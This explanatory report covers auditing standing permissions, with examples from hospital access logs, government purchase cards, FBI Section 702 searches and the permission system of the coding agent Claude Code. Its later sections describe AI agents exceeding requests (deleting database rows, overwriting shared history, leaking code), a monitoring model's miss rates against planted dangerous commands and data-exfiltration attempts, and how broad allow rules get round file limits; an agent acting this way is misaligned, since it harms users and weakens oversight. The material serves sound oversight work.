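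The same study suggests that screening should be frequent. Of the 219 employees who received an email warning on the night of the access, 4 committed another breach, compared with 90 of the 225 who received none. More than a quarter of the repeat breaches in the unwarned group came within ten days, so a quarterly audit would have found them too late. The size of the effect deserves some caution because the paper calls the trial nonrandomized but also describes selecting employees at random, and because one author works for Protenus, which sells such monitoring. The paper doesn't report the number of false alarms, so it doesn't contradict Yan and colleagues.

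An access without an explanation may still be proper. If 6% of a week's 4.5 million accesses had no explanation, somebody would have to examine 270,000 of them. At Michigan, many of the unexplained accesses came from staff who serve the whole hospital, such as the nurses who help with intravenous lines, and the data didn't record which patients they had treated. Better records would explain many of these accesses.

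The shop can use this approach to look for the $40 refund that the six tests missed. Software can search the courier's records, returned parcels and customers' complaints for evidence that supports the reason given in the log. If a kettle arrived and nobody complained about it, the search would find nothing to explain its refund.

### When staff override the limits

Some hospitals restrict access but let staff override the restriction in an emergency, which is known as "breaking the glass". As *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes it, the clinician must give a reason, the system logs the access automatically, and somebody reviews it afterwards. An auditor can flag every override, but only if overrides are rare.

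Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the logs of a hospital where staff used the override too often for it to count as an exception. The log was huge, and many of the recorded reasons were preset or uninformative, so the researchers judged that auditing it for misuse was infeasible. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which staff used this kind of self-authorisation to open about half of 100,000 patient records. When half the records are flagged, an auditor can't use the flag to narrow down which ones to read by much.

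Rostad and Edsberg found that the informative reasons showed what access the staff regularly needed. The hospital could then grant that access in the normal way and reserve the override for exceptions.

Vanderbilt took a narrower approach in 2018, when it introduced a warning for the records of celebrities and other public figures. Users must enter a justification to continue. Yan and colleagues examined three months of alert logs and found that 18.6% of users who received a warning turned back. Some may have been snooping, but others may have had a good reason and preferred to avoid trouble, so a high rate of turning back is not clear evidence that warnings stop misuse.

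### Looking for split purchases

US government agencies give employees payment cards for small purchases, up to a limit per purchase. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Misuse of Government Purchase Cards*, the usual limit rose from $2,500 to $3,000 in 2006 and to $10,000 in 2017. Federal rules forbid employees to split one purchase into several to stay under the limit, according to the law firm Jackson Kelly's *GSA Releases Audit Report of its Purchase Card Program*. Like the hospital records example, this one involves people rather than automated systems.

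To find possible splits, software can group purchases by the same employee from the same seller within a few days, then flag any group whose total exceeds the limit even though each purchase is below it. The software has to use the limit in force when the purchases were made, because two $2,000 purchases might be an illegal split in 2005 but would together fit within the limit in 2019.

A reviewer still has to decide whether the purchases belonged together. An employee who buys printer paper on Monday and a desk on Wednesday may have needed both. Auditors often have time to read only some of the flags. In Maryland, Prince George's County Council's *Office of Procurement Purchasing Card Program* (2025) identified 123 possible splits in the 2023 fiscal year, and the auditors reviewed 13 of them. The results for those 13 don't show how many of the other 110 were innocent.

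Combining payments can hide violations too. *Controls Over Purchase Card Facility Repairs*, an audit by the U.S. Postal Service's inspector general, found three split payments. It also found that 33 of 40 managers paid in batches, which made violations harder for approvers to spot. Staff had not kept supporting documents for 252 of 890 transactions, so there may have been more than three splits.

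The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, combines screening with random samples. GAO's *Government Purchase Cards* (2017) used a stratified random sample of 300 from more than 17 million small purchases made in fiscal year 2014. It estimated that 22% lacked complete records of the approval process, with a margin of error of 5 percentage points. Separately, auditors searched selected categories of purchases for signs of impropriety and found little.

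An employee can buy something legitimate and lose the paperwork, so the 22% is not a rate of improper purchases. But missing records weaken the reassuring result of the search, and GAO warned that they make fraud harder to detect. The audit that Jackson Kelly summarised found a larger gap at the General Services Administration, which helps run the card programme. Of 35 randomly sampled transactions, 23 lacked required documents, and follow-up resolved only 6.

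GAO left the Department of the Interior out of the 22% because the department had given its cardholders blanket authority for most small purchases and didn't require a record of the request or approval. GAO recommended that the department start keeping these records. The department replied that this would cost more than it saved. GAO answered that agencies could still authorise purchases in advance, but in terms "broad, but not unlimited". That seems right, since an auditor needs some stated limit to test a purchase against.

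An auditor may also report few violations because it checked few or no transactions. The Commerce Department's inspector general reported one pending violation for fiscal year 2025. It had used the previous year's trends to assess the risk of improper purchases but had not audited any card transactions from fiscal year 2025. Its count therefore can't be used to estimate how often employees followed the rules.

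### Getting a compliance rate

Screening alone can't give a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many faults it missed. GAO's *Purchase Card Audit Guide* covers statistical samples and data mining separately, and lists the purposes of data mining as "detection, illustration, and disclosure". For GAO's 2008 report *Governmentwide Purchase Cards*, auditors used a sample to test agencies' controls and data mining to find individual abuses. GAO stated that it had not designed the work to determine the overall extent of improper purchases.

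Counting only confirmed faults overstates compliance, because the tests miss some improper refunds. Suppose the shop reads all 1,112 flags and confirms 320 faults. In 40,000 refunds, that implies a compliance rate of 99.2%, while the true rate is 99.0%. The error looks small, but worse tests would increase it and make the shop look better. If the tests caught only 20% of improper refunds, the shop would confirm 80 faults and report 99.8%. Counting every flag as a fault would give 97.2%, which is too low because most flags are false.

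A random sample of the unflagged refunds fills the gap. The auditor scales up the faults in that sample and adds them to the confirmed ones:

total faults = confirmed faults + unflagged refunds × (faults in sample ÷ sample size)

With 80 faults hidden among the 38,888 unflagged refunds, a sample of 300 would usually give one of these results:

| Faults in the sample | Chance of this result | Estimated faults missed | Estimated total | Estimated compliance rate |
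|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 0 | 320 | 99.2% |
| 1 | 33% | 130 | 450 | 98.9% |
| 2 | 10% | 259 | 579 | 98.6% |

The auditor should also report the uncertainty. Even if she finds no improper refunds in the sample, up to about 390 unflagged refunds could plausibly be improper, which would put the compliance rate at 98.2%. If she has time to read only some of the flagged refunds, she can sample those at random too and scale up the number of faults she finds in the same way.

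The auditor should mix the sampled refunds with the flagged ones before giving them to reviewers, because someone who knows that software flagged a refund may judge it more harshly. If reviewers find a fault in the sample, the auditor should work out why every test missed it, which may suggest a new test for the next audit. Adding a test will change the number of flags even if the agent behaves as before, so the shop should compare estimated compliance rates between quarters rather than counts of flags.

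## Deciding whether to renew, narrow or withdraw a permission

Before she sees the audit results, the shop's manager should set the rates of improper refunds at which she would renew, narrow or withdraw the agent's permission. Suppose the auditor finds that about 2% of the agent's refunds were improper, and about 8% of its refunds above $50. If she hasn't already set her thresholds, 2% will look acceptable to her if she likes how quickly the agent works.

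The shop needs thresholds for four different responses:

| Response | What triggers it | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves the action first | The size or type of a single action | A refund above $100 |
| Somebody reviews past actions | Unusual activity, or a date | More than 1,000 refunds in a day |
| The permission expires | A date, or a total that the agent has used up | 31 December |
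| The shop withdraws the permission | Faults that reviewers have confirmed | Three or more faults in 60 reviewed refunds |

An approval threshold applies to one action at a time, so it won't catch many small mistakes that add up. Crossing a review threshold only prompts someone to check the activity, since a busy day may have an innocent cause. Permissions can expire without evidence of a fault, so expiry is the best protection against forgotten ones. Withdrawing a permission does require evidence, and the shop has to decide in advance how much.

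Withdrawal can also be partial. In 2009 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court let the NSA keep collecting call records but went back to approving searches case by case. The coding agent Claude Code goes back to asking its user for approval after its safety checks have blocked it repeatedly. The shop could send refunds above $50 to a clerk and leave the rest to the agent.

An expiry date is useful only if the activity stops when nobody renews the permission. Section 702, the law behind the FBI's searches, lapsed in June 2026, but the court's yearly approval lets collection continue until 17 March 2027, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Letting collection continue avoids a sudden loss of intelligence but makes the expiry date easier to ignore.

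Each permission's renewal should also be a separate decision. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* reports that more than two dozen advocacy groups asked Congress not to put the renewal into a larger must-pass bill, because this would avoid an open debate and vote on reforms. A manager who renews forty systems' permissions with one signature creates the same problem on a smaller scale.

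An organisation may have good reasons to renew a permission despite a known fault. In March 2026 the surveillance court approved another year of Section 702 collection although it objected to analysts' search filters, according to *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*. The ruling is secret, so outsiders can't tell what conditions the court attached. An organisation that renews a faulty permission should write the repair and its deadline into the new one.

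### Setting thresholds by cost

Prior approval of an action is worth its cost when

p × c × L × (1 − v) > r

Here p is the chance that the action is wrong, c is the chance that the approver notices, L is the loss if it goes ahead, v is the share of that loss the shop could recover later, and r is the cost of the check, including any delay.

Suppose a proper check takes a clerk ten minutes and costs $5, and the clerk notices 80% of improper refunds. The shop can't recover money once it has paid a customer, so v is 0. For a $40 refund with a 2% chance of being improper, the check prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.8 × $40 = $0.64, so it isn't worth the $5.

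Large refunds are different because 8% of them are improper. The check pays for itself when 0.08 × 0.8 × L is more than $5, so the refund, L, must be above about $78. The manager therefore has a reason to lower the agent's cap from $100 to about $80. If the shop could recover half of each improper refund, the break-even point would rise to about $156 and the present cap would be fine.

Some actions need approval even if mistakes are very unlikely. If sending a shop's income to the wrong bank account could cost $500,000, and the chance of that mistake is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $50 each time. A check that reliably catches the mistake is therefore worth making if it costs less than $50.

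The result depends heavily on c, the share of improper refunds that clerks notice. If tired clerks notice only 40%, the break-even point for large refunds doubles to $156. A shop that lowers its approval threshold too far may tire its clerks and get worse checks on the refunds that matter most. The formula also leaves out losses that are hard to price, such as lost customer trust, so it is better for ruling out pointless checks than for justifying risky permissions.

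To decide how often to review the agent, the shop can estimate how quickly losses would build up. Suppose a software update made 10% of the agent's refunds improper. At 440 refunds a day and $40 each, the shop would lose about $1,760 a day. If it reviews 60 refunds at the end of every quarter, the fault would run for 45 days on average and cost about $79,000. If weekly reviews caught the fault at the first opportunity, the loss would be about $6,000.

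Each review of 60 refunds takes ten hours and costs $300, so weekly reviews would cost $3,600 more per quarter than a single review. The extra reviews are worth the cost if the chance of such an update in any quarter is above about 5%. A system that changes often therefore needs more frequent reviews than one that has run the same code for years.

### How often a withdrawal rule is wrong

Suppose the shop reviews 60 randomly chosen refunds and withdraws the permission if it finds three or more faults. If the agent's true fault rate is 2%, the chance of finding no more than two faults is

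0.98⁶⁰ + 60 × 0.02 × 0.98⁵⁹ + 1,770 × 0.02² × 0.98⁵⁸ = 0.88

The terms are the chances of zero, one and two faults, and 1,770 is the number of ways to choose two refunds from 60. The shop would therefore withdraw the permission about 12% of the time, even though it may be willing to accept a 2% fault rate. If the true rate is 10%, the same calculation gives 0.05, so the shop would keep a bad permission about 5% of the time.

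The table compares this rule with some alternatives.

| Withdraw after | Withdrawn at a true rate of 2% | Withdrawn at 5% | Kept at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more faults in 60 | 34% | 81% | 1% |
| 3 or more faults in 60 | 12% | 58% | 5% |
| 4 or more faults in 60 | 3% | 35% | 14% |
| 6 or more faults in 120 | 3% | 56% | 2% |

With 60 reviews, the shop can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. Doubling the sample reduces both but takes ten more hours. At 5%, the decision is close to a coin toss under every rule in the table. This matters less if 5% lies between the rates the shop would accept and those it would refuse, since neither decision would then be a serious mistake.

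Repeating the test makes at least one false alarm more likely. An agent with a steady fault rate of 2% has about a 40% chance of losing its permission at least once in four quarterly reviews. With weekly reviews, the chance is about 81% within a single quarter. The shop could instead draw a second sample of 60 when it finds three or more faults, and withdraw the permission only if the second sample also contains three or more. This reduces the false alarm rate at each review from 12% to 1.4%, but an agent with a 10% fault rate would then keep its permission about 10% of the time. The shop can limit the damage by requiring prior approval while it reviews the second sample.

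These figures assume that faults occur independently, but three faults from one session may all come from one misread rule. Correcting the rule then makes more sense than withdrawing the permission. The shop also needs a limit on how many refunds can be impossible for reviewers to judge. An agent with two confirmed faults and eight answers of "can't tell" would pass the test, but the manager shouldn't renew its permission until the records improve.

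### Earning an exemption in Texas and Utah

American health insurers often require doctors to get approval before giving a treatment. Texas's "gold card" law, House Bill 3459 (2021), lets doctors earn an exemption. In its original form, the law exempted a doctor from prior approval for a particular service if the insurer had approved at least 90% of the doctor's requests for it during an evaluation period. The insurer could later check a random sample of 5 to 20 claims, and end the exemption if fewer than 90% met its criteria for medical necessity. (Texas amended the scheme in 2025, so these are the original figures.)

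The sample size greatly affects how many failures a doctor can have before losing the exemption. With 20 claims, the doctor loses it after three failures, since two still leave 90%. With five claims, one failure is enough, because four out of five is only 80%.

| | Sample of 5 | Sample of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor whose claims fail 5% of the time loses the exemption | 23% | 8% |
| Doctor whose claims fail 20% of the time keeps it | 33% | 21% |

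With the smaller sample, more good doctors lose their exemption and fewer bad ones are caught. The law gives doctors a right to an independent review, which helps those who lose an exemption through bad luck but does nothing about those who keep one through good luck.

Utah is trying something similar with an AI system. In January 2026 the state announced a trial in which a system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Under the terms announced at the time, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before they take effect. After that, the system can renew prescriptions without prior review, and doctors check its work later.

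A clean record over 250 renewals would show with 95% confidence that the fault rate is no higher than about 1.2%. That is much stronger evidence than 20 insurance claims, but a system that made a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 renewals would still have a 78% chance of making none in the first 250. The stakes are also higher, because an unnecessary treatment mostly costs an insurer money, while a mistaken renewal may leave a patient taking the wrong medicine for weeks before a check finds the error. Utah's approach is therefore safest for medicines where a mistaken renewal does little harm before somebody reviews it.

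A past record is also a less reliable guide to an AI system than to a doctor, because a company can replace the model behind the system in an afternoon. An organisation that copies either scheme should require prior approval again after a major update, at least until the system has passed a new set of reviews.

### How the FBI corrected its searches

The FBI's reforms are a test of whether an organisation can correct overuse of a permission without withdrawing it. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, reviewers began to notice a rise in improper searches of Section 702 data around 2016. One set of batch searches covered more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The FBI's systems also included Section 702 data in every search unless the user opted out, which was meant to keep staff from missing a threat. In the summer of 2021, the FBI changed the default to require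 users to opt in.

In June 2021 the FBI began requiring a lawyer's approval for any batch of 100 or more queries. Someone with 150 phone numbers could have avoided this by running two batches of 75. The Inspector General's office doesn't report that anyone did so, but in September 2023 the FBI extended the requirement to every batch. Reviewers had traced tens of thousands of improper queries to batches from 2019 through 2021. After the 2023 change they found only two that failed the legal standard.

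Staff also nearly stopped using batches. They ran 153 approved batches in the nine months from March 2022, but only 29 in the 21 months from September 2023. The earlier figure probably leaves out batches of fewer than 100 queries, which didn't need approval, so the real fall may have been larger. Some of the reduction in faults came from running fewer batches, though approval may well have improved the ones staff still ran.

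**Written reasons.** From 2019, FBI staff had to justify a search that used an American's details, but they could pick the reason from a list. The surveillance court doubted this worked, and in autumn 2021 the FBI made staff write the reason in their own words before seeing the results. Some found ways to read the results without writing anything. Since September 2023 they have had to write the reason before the search runs, which removed those workarounds. The share of reviewed queries that failed the legal standard fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to under 1% after April 2024, and the Inspector General's office thinks written reasons probably contributed.

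At the FBI, a lawyer's approval for a search lasts at most 180 days. Reviewers found two searches on sensitive subjects that staff had run after their approvals expired. People who have to count the days themselves will occasionally miss an expiry date. Users already enter the approval date in the FBI's software, so it could block any search run more than 180 days later.

In June 2023 the FBI introduced penalties that increase with each negligent mistake an employee makes within 24 months. After the first, the employee loses access until they complete more training. After the second, a lawyer must also approve all of their searches for two weeks to a year. After the third, the employee loses access during a full review and may lose it permanently. These penalties restrict or withdraw one employee's access without changing anyone else's.

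The FBI decided more than 800 cases under this system by November 2024 and found negligence in six. Nobody had reached the second step. That may mean the first penalty works, but six people are weak evidence. Official accounts differ on how strict the system is. ODNI wrote in March 2026 that anyone involved in a faulty search immediately loses access until a review is complete. The Inspector General's office had earlier found that suspension was not automatic and that officials sometimes waived it for errors such as typing mistakes. The FBI may have changed its practice in between.

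### Fewer searches, and perhaps too few

The number of searches for Americans' information fell sharply during the reforms:

| Counting period | U.S.-person queries | Change | Main reforms in the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 to November 2021 | 2,964,643 | | New default; approval for large batches |
| December 2021 to November 2022 | 119,383 | −96% | Approval for sensitive subjects |
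| December 2022 to November 2023 | 57,094 | −52% | Penalties; approval for all batches; reasons before searches |
| December 2023 to November 2024 | 5,518 | −90% | Approval for every U.S.-person query |
| 2025 | 7,413 | +34% | |

ODNI labels the figures from 2022 onwards as calendar years, but the Inspector General's table gives the December-to-November periods shown here. The 2025 figure probably also runs from December to November. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* describes an FBI letter that mentions December 2024 and November 2025, though the article reads as if each of those two months had its own total.

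The choice of starting year also affects how successful the reforms look. The Department of Justice's *FBI Remedial Measures Produce ~ 98% Query Compliance Rate* cites a fall of more than 98% in queries from 2021 to 2023. But batches from one investigation into foreign hackers had greatly inflated the 2021 total. The fall from the 2020 total of 852,894 queries was still 93%.

Several reforms took effect close together, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. The surveillance court concluded, however, that the new default was the only apparent explanation for the drop in the three months after it took effect. An organisation that wants to learn more about the effects of its own reforms could introduce them in some offices before others. The Inspector General's office suggested a pilot of this kind if the FBI ever lets supervisors who aren't lawyers approve searches.

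A fall in searches is good for privacy if the missing ones were unnecessary. But several officials at the FBI and the National Security Division feared that staff were also skipping necessary searches and could therefore miss a serious threat. The officials blamed paperwork, repeated questions from auditors and fear of punishment, which some staff called "FISA jail". Other staff had reportedly decided that the searches were not worth the effort.

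This evidence is mostly second-hand. None of the staff who ran searches told the Inspector General's office that they were personally reluctant, though people may not want to admit this to an investigator. Nobody had analysed the causes of the decline. One field office had required written reasons and a lawyer's approval for all of its Section 702 searches since June 2023, and its staff said the burden was reasonable and that they liked having a record that would protect them later. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board suggests that the reforms deter unnecessary searches but may also deter useful ones.

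The share of searches that found anything fell from 38% in 2024 to 28% in 2025, according to the letter. Multiplying these shares by the totals gives about 2,100 successful searches in each year, so the extra 1,900 searches in 2025 did not increase the number that found something. This is some reason to doubt that staff had been skipping many productive searches in 2024. But the two years involved different cases, and an empty result can be useful if it helps to clear a suspect.

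A better test would use a random sample of investigations instead of searches. Reviewers could decide where a search would have been justified and check whether anybody ran it. The shop needs a similar test for its agent. If the manager punishes every improper refund, the developers may make the agent refuse refunds to customers with broken kettles. A review of completed refunds would miss those refusals and show excellent compliance.

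The FBI would also need a record of refusals. Its former deputy director said he had declined several searches on sensitive subjects, but the FBI had kept no list of them. The Inspector General's office recommended keeping one and suggested a spreadsheet would do. The FBI replied that this would take resources without further protecting anyone's privacy. The Inspector General's office has the better argument, because without a record of refusals nobody can check whether the deputy director applied the same standard to everyone.

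### Who does the auditing

By 2026, a lawyer reviewed every FBI search for an American's information beforehand, and the FBI's internal auditors and the National Security Division each reviewed it afterward.

The FBI's internal audit office was understaffed. During the Inspector General's review, its national security unit had three employees, three contractors whose contract was due to end in 2026, and more than a dozen vacant posts. In March 2025 the FBI told the office's staff that it would become part of another division and lose its own assistant director. The Inspector General's office could not yet tell whether this would make the audits less effective, but an audit office is less able to report bad news without a senior official of its own.

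Two complete reviews could still be useful if each caught faults that the other missed. In practice, the National Security Division consulted the internal auditors' worksheet before contacting staff, to avoid asking them the same questions twice, but this made the second review less independent.

The National Security Division is the more independent of the two because it sits outside the FBI and has to report faults to the court. But it can't search the FBI's systems itself and relies on logs the FBI provides. Independence therefore depends on where auditors get their records as well as on who employs them. At the shop, the auditor shouldn't report to the head of customer service if that person's bonus depends on fast refunds. She should also get the statement directly from the payment company and send her findings to someone who can withdraw the permission.

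The 2024 law required the Department of Justice to audit every U.S.-person query, but that requirement was to end by 20 April 2026 at the latest. The Inspector General's office recommended that the National Security Division continue the audits after that date, and the FBI promised in September 2025 to keep working with the division on the reviews. ODNI reported in March 2026 that both offices were still reviewing 100% of these queries. These statements all predate the deadline, so they don't show that the full review continued after it.

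Congress has not agreed on a replacement. Banner and Backbone reports that the House passed a bill in April that would require ODNI to review every such search monthly, but in June the Senate voted 47–52 against taking it up. If an audit requirement ends before the permission it covers, people can keep using the permission with less scrutiny. The shop can avoid this by making the permission expire if nobody completes the audit.

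### Should standing permissions exist at all?

Some security specialists want to replace standing permissions with ones that last only as long as a task, a goal known as zero standing privilege. The case is strong where stolen credentials are the main concern. If each refund takes ten seconds to pay, the refund agent needs its payment permission for about 73 minutes a day. If the permission existed only during those seconds, an attacker who stole the agent's credentials couldn't make payments during the other 95% of the day. Short-lived permissions also can't remain for months after a project ends, and each grant can leave a record of the task that required it.

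Short-lived permissions do much less to prevent overuse by the agent itself. Even a ten-second permission gives the agent enough time to refund $40 to a customer who changed her mind.

Somebody or something also has to issue all those permissions. If a person does it, the shop is back to 40,000 approvals a quarter and the fatigue they cause. If software does it under a rule such as "allow a payment whenever there is an open refund request", the rule itself becomes a standing permission, because it authorises many future actions in advance. An auditor still has to check whether the rule allows the wrong refunds.

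The software that issues permissions also becomes a valuable target, because whoever controls it can grant themselves any permission. If it fails at night, the backups fail too. These risks may be worth accepting for a large company with a security team, but a small shop could easily end up with a system that nobody there knows how to repair.

An audit can justify keeping a standing permission only if somebody acts on the results. The FBI's reviewers kept finding improper searches for years, and the situation improved only after the FBI changed its software and approval rules. However, requiring prior approval may have discouraged searches that staff needed, so defenders of standing permissions can cite the FBI's experience as a warning against approving every use individually.

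Short-lived access suits powerful actions that are rare and easy to plan, because the effort of issuing it is small compared with the possible harm. A standing permission with a firm cap and regular audits suits frequent actions that each do little damage. Emergency powers are powerful and rarely used, but they are an exception because there may be no time to request them.

The shop could therefore remove the 48 of the refund agent's 60 permissions that nobody can explain, including the power to change the bank account. It would grant the two tax permissions for one day each January. It would keep the power to cancel refunds during a fraud attack, and set an alert for whenever the agent uses it. The manager would renew the nine permissions in regular use for another quarter and lower the refund cap to $80.

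## Auditing AI agents that act without asking each time

The shop's manager can write down the refund agent's limits once and review them every quarter. People who use coding agents usually set the limits themselves, in the middle of a job, and may change them several times in an afternoon. An auditor who arrives months later may find that nobody remembers why a particular permission exists.

Claude Code is a well-documented example because its maker, the AI company Anthropic, publishes both the tool's permission rules and figures on how people use them.

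### Rules, remembered answers and modes

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that change files, run commands or reach the network. The user can write an allow rule, which names commands that the agent may run without asking. According to Anthropic's documentation, a rule can cover one exact command or, with an asterisk, every command that matches a pattern. For example, "git log *" lets the agent read a project's history, while "git *" lets it run any command in the version-control program Git, including those that discard work.

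Users can also create a rule by choosing "Yes, and don't ask again", an answer many prompts offer. For a command, this saves a permanent rule that applies throughout the project. Approving one long command this way can save up to five rules. Approval for file edits lasts only until the session ends.

Suppose Tom, a developer at the shop, clicks "don't ask again" so that the agent can run database tests. This creates a rule that will still work a year later, even if the tests move elsewhere that week. The rule contains only the command, so an auditor can't tell from it why Tom gave the permission or how long he meant it to last. *Lingering Authority* (2026) proposes software that withdraws a coding agent's access when the subtask that justified it ends.

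Changing the mode affects far more actions at once:

| Mode | What runs without a question to the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading the project's files, read-only commands, and anything an allow rule covers |
| Accept edits | Also file edits and common file commands, including deletion, inside the project folder |
| Auto | Most actions, with a second AI model checking those that could do damage |
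| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, apart from actions that the user has forbidden and a few that always need an answer |

Users can switch modes during a session with a keystroke. A user might approve the first ten commands in manual mode and then let the next two hundred run in bypass mode. The auditor therefore needs to know which mode was in force at each action, not just at the start of the session. An organisation can avoid part of this problem by turning bypass mode off for everyone.

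### Why "any Python command" means almost anything

Because Python is a programming language, a rule that allows any Python command lets an agent run any program it can write, even though the rule names only one program. Suppose Tom adds this rule so that the agent can total the week's sales. It would also let the agent delete the sales records, send the customer list to another company, or raise the refund cap from $100 to $1,000. The main remaining limit is what Tom's own account can access.

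Tom may have another rule that forbids Claude Code's file tools to open the folder of customers' addresses, but Anthropic warns that such a rule doesn't stop a Python program from opening the files itself. To enforce the limit on every program, Tom would need a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the operating system controls what programs can access. He could also replace the broad rule with one that allows only the sales script, provided somebody reviews changes to the script.

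Auditors should first look for permission rules that cover a whole programming language or every command, because counting the rules doesn't show how much each one allows.

### What users allow in practice

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created their own allow rule for commands. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed every command, and another 43% had rules for Python or similar languages, which it considers practically equivalent to allowing every command. The wording leaves open whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all active users, about 48% of active users had given the agent almost free use of their accounts; otherwise, about 24% had.

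A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The share of users who work that way could be smaller, because a few people who start twenty sessions a day could account for much of the total. Of the users, 62% had at some point either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a command.

When Claude Code did ask, users approved 97% of the prompts. The 93% mentioned near the start of this report comes from an earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Neither figure shows how often users were wrong, because if 97% of the commands were safe, a perfectly careful user would also have approved 97% of them.

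Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, and suggests that they approve commands by reflex. The comparison between plans and commands is weak, because people may reject a plan for being clumsy or incomplete rather than dangerous. Measuring how careful users are requires showing them commands they should refuse.

### An automated check in place of the user

In auto mode, a second AI model decides whether to allow many of the actions that a user would otherwise have to approve. This mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans on 14 August 2026, and it is now the usual starting mode on every plan, according to Anthropic's current documentation. In October the company announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

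The check is a form of prior approval, but it normally doesn't apply when the agent reads files, edits files inside the project, or runs commands covered by narrow allow rules. The agent still takes these actions under a standing permission. An auditor can review the edits in the project's version history.

When a user enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends rules broad enough to let it run any program, such as Tom's Python rule, and restores them when the user leaves that mode. The settings file doesn't change, so an auditor who finds the rule there can't assume it was in force on a given day.

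The model behind the check receives the user's messages and most of the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the model to approve an action. An auditor can similarly compare each action with the user's request before reading the agent's explanation.

The auditor also needs the conversation, because a user may state a limit only there. If a user tells the agent not to publish a change until he has read it, the check should block publication until he lifts the limit. But Claude Code doesn't save his instruction as a rule. In a long session, the software may shorten the conversation and drop the message, which can remove the limit. When a limit has to hold, Anthropic recommends setting a rule that forbids the action.

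### A test with planted commands

To compare this check with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. (The dangerous command never ran.)

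The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also published the number of cases in which only one of them stopped the command, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the check for each command would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone.

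Fatigue explains only part of this. The testers already approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session, and that rose to about 95% after 50 or more prompts.

People protecting their own company's database might check more carefully than testers with nothing at stake. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful. Even if real users were three times as attentive, they would refuse only about 41%, so the conclusion that manual approval is a weak safeguard seems sound.

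The 89% figure deserves more doubt because Anthropic was testing its own product and didn't specify in its account who chose the dangerous commands or how many different ones there were. If the testers saw only ten different commands, the result would be poor evidence about other commands. The commands were also clearly dangerous, while an agent that oversteps in real work often does something that looks helpful.

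Anthropic's other tests of the check used different cases and gave different miss rates:

| Cases | Number | Share the check missed |
|---|---|---|
| Commands planted among the testers' prompts | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real actions in which the agent went beyond its user's request | 52 | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, after improvements to the check | Not published | 7% |

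An outside test was much less favourable. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) cites a miss rate as high as 81% and reports that the check did not cover 36.8% of the actions in that test.

The 52 real actions are probably the most relevant to an audit, but with so few of them, the true miss rate for such actions could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. The set also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, because Anthropic collected it from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. In that test, the check ran on an older model than it does now.

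In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the agent overwrites the project's shared history, and the check treats the request as permission. The check has most trouble judging purpose, as does a reviewer of the shop's refunds. An auditor who samples the actions it allowed should therefore concentrate on those that destroyed, published or changed something shared after a vaguely worded request.

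Anthropic doesn't claim that the check makes people unnecessary. It still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Planted commands can't show how much harm occurs in ordinary work, so Anthropic had an AI model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 on two scales from 0 to 10. Anthropic's safety systems had flagged these sessions, and the customers had agreed to let it use their data.

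The first scale measured harm. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a working company database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. An auditor needs both, because the same deletion can be proper or improper:

| What the agent did | Harm | Did the user ask for it? | Likely finding |
|---|---|---|---|
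| Deleted last year's orders from the shop's database | High | Yes, explicitly | Within the limits, if the user had the authority to ask |
| Deleted the same orders while fixing a slow web page | High | No | Serious overuse |
| Overwrote a scratch file while fixing the page | None | No | Minor overuse, or none if the task implied it |

An unrequested action that scored 7 or more for harm occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic reports that manual sessions had the higher rate at every level of severity it tested.

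These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so differences in flagging could explain the whole gap between the two modes. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contained serious unrequested harm, and the safety systems flagged all 63. If they also flagged enough harmless sessions to bring the totals to 1,000 in manual mode and 2,625 in auto mode, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally safe. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the published figures are consistent with it.

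Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review risky changes themselves, so manual sessions may involve more work on important systems, where a mistake does more damage. But sessions in auto mode can run longer without interruption, which gives the agent more chances to do harm. Without random assignment, nobody can tell which effect is larger.

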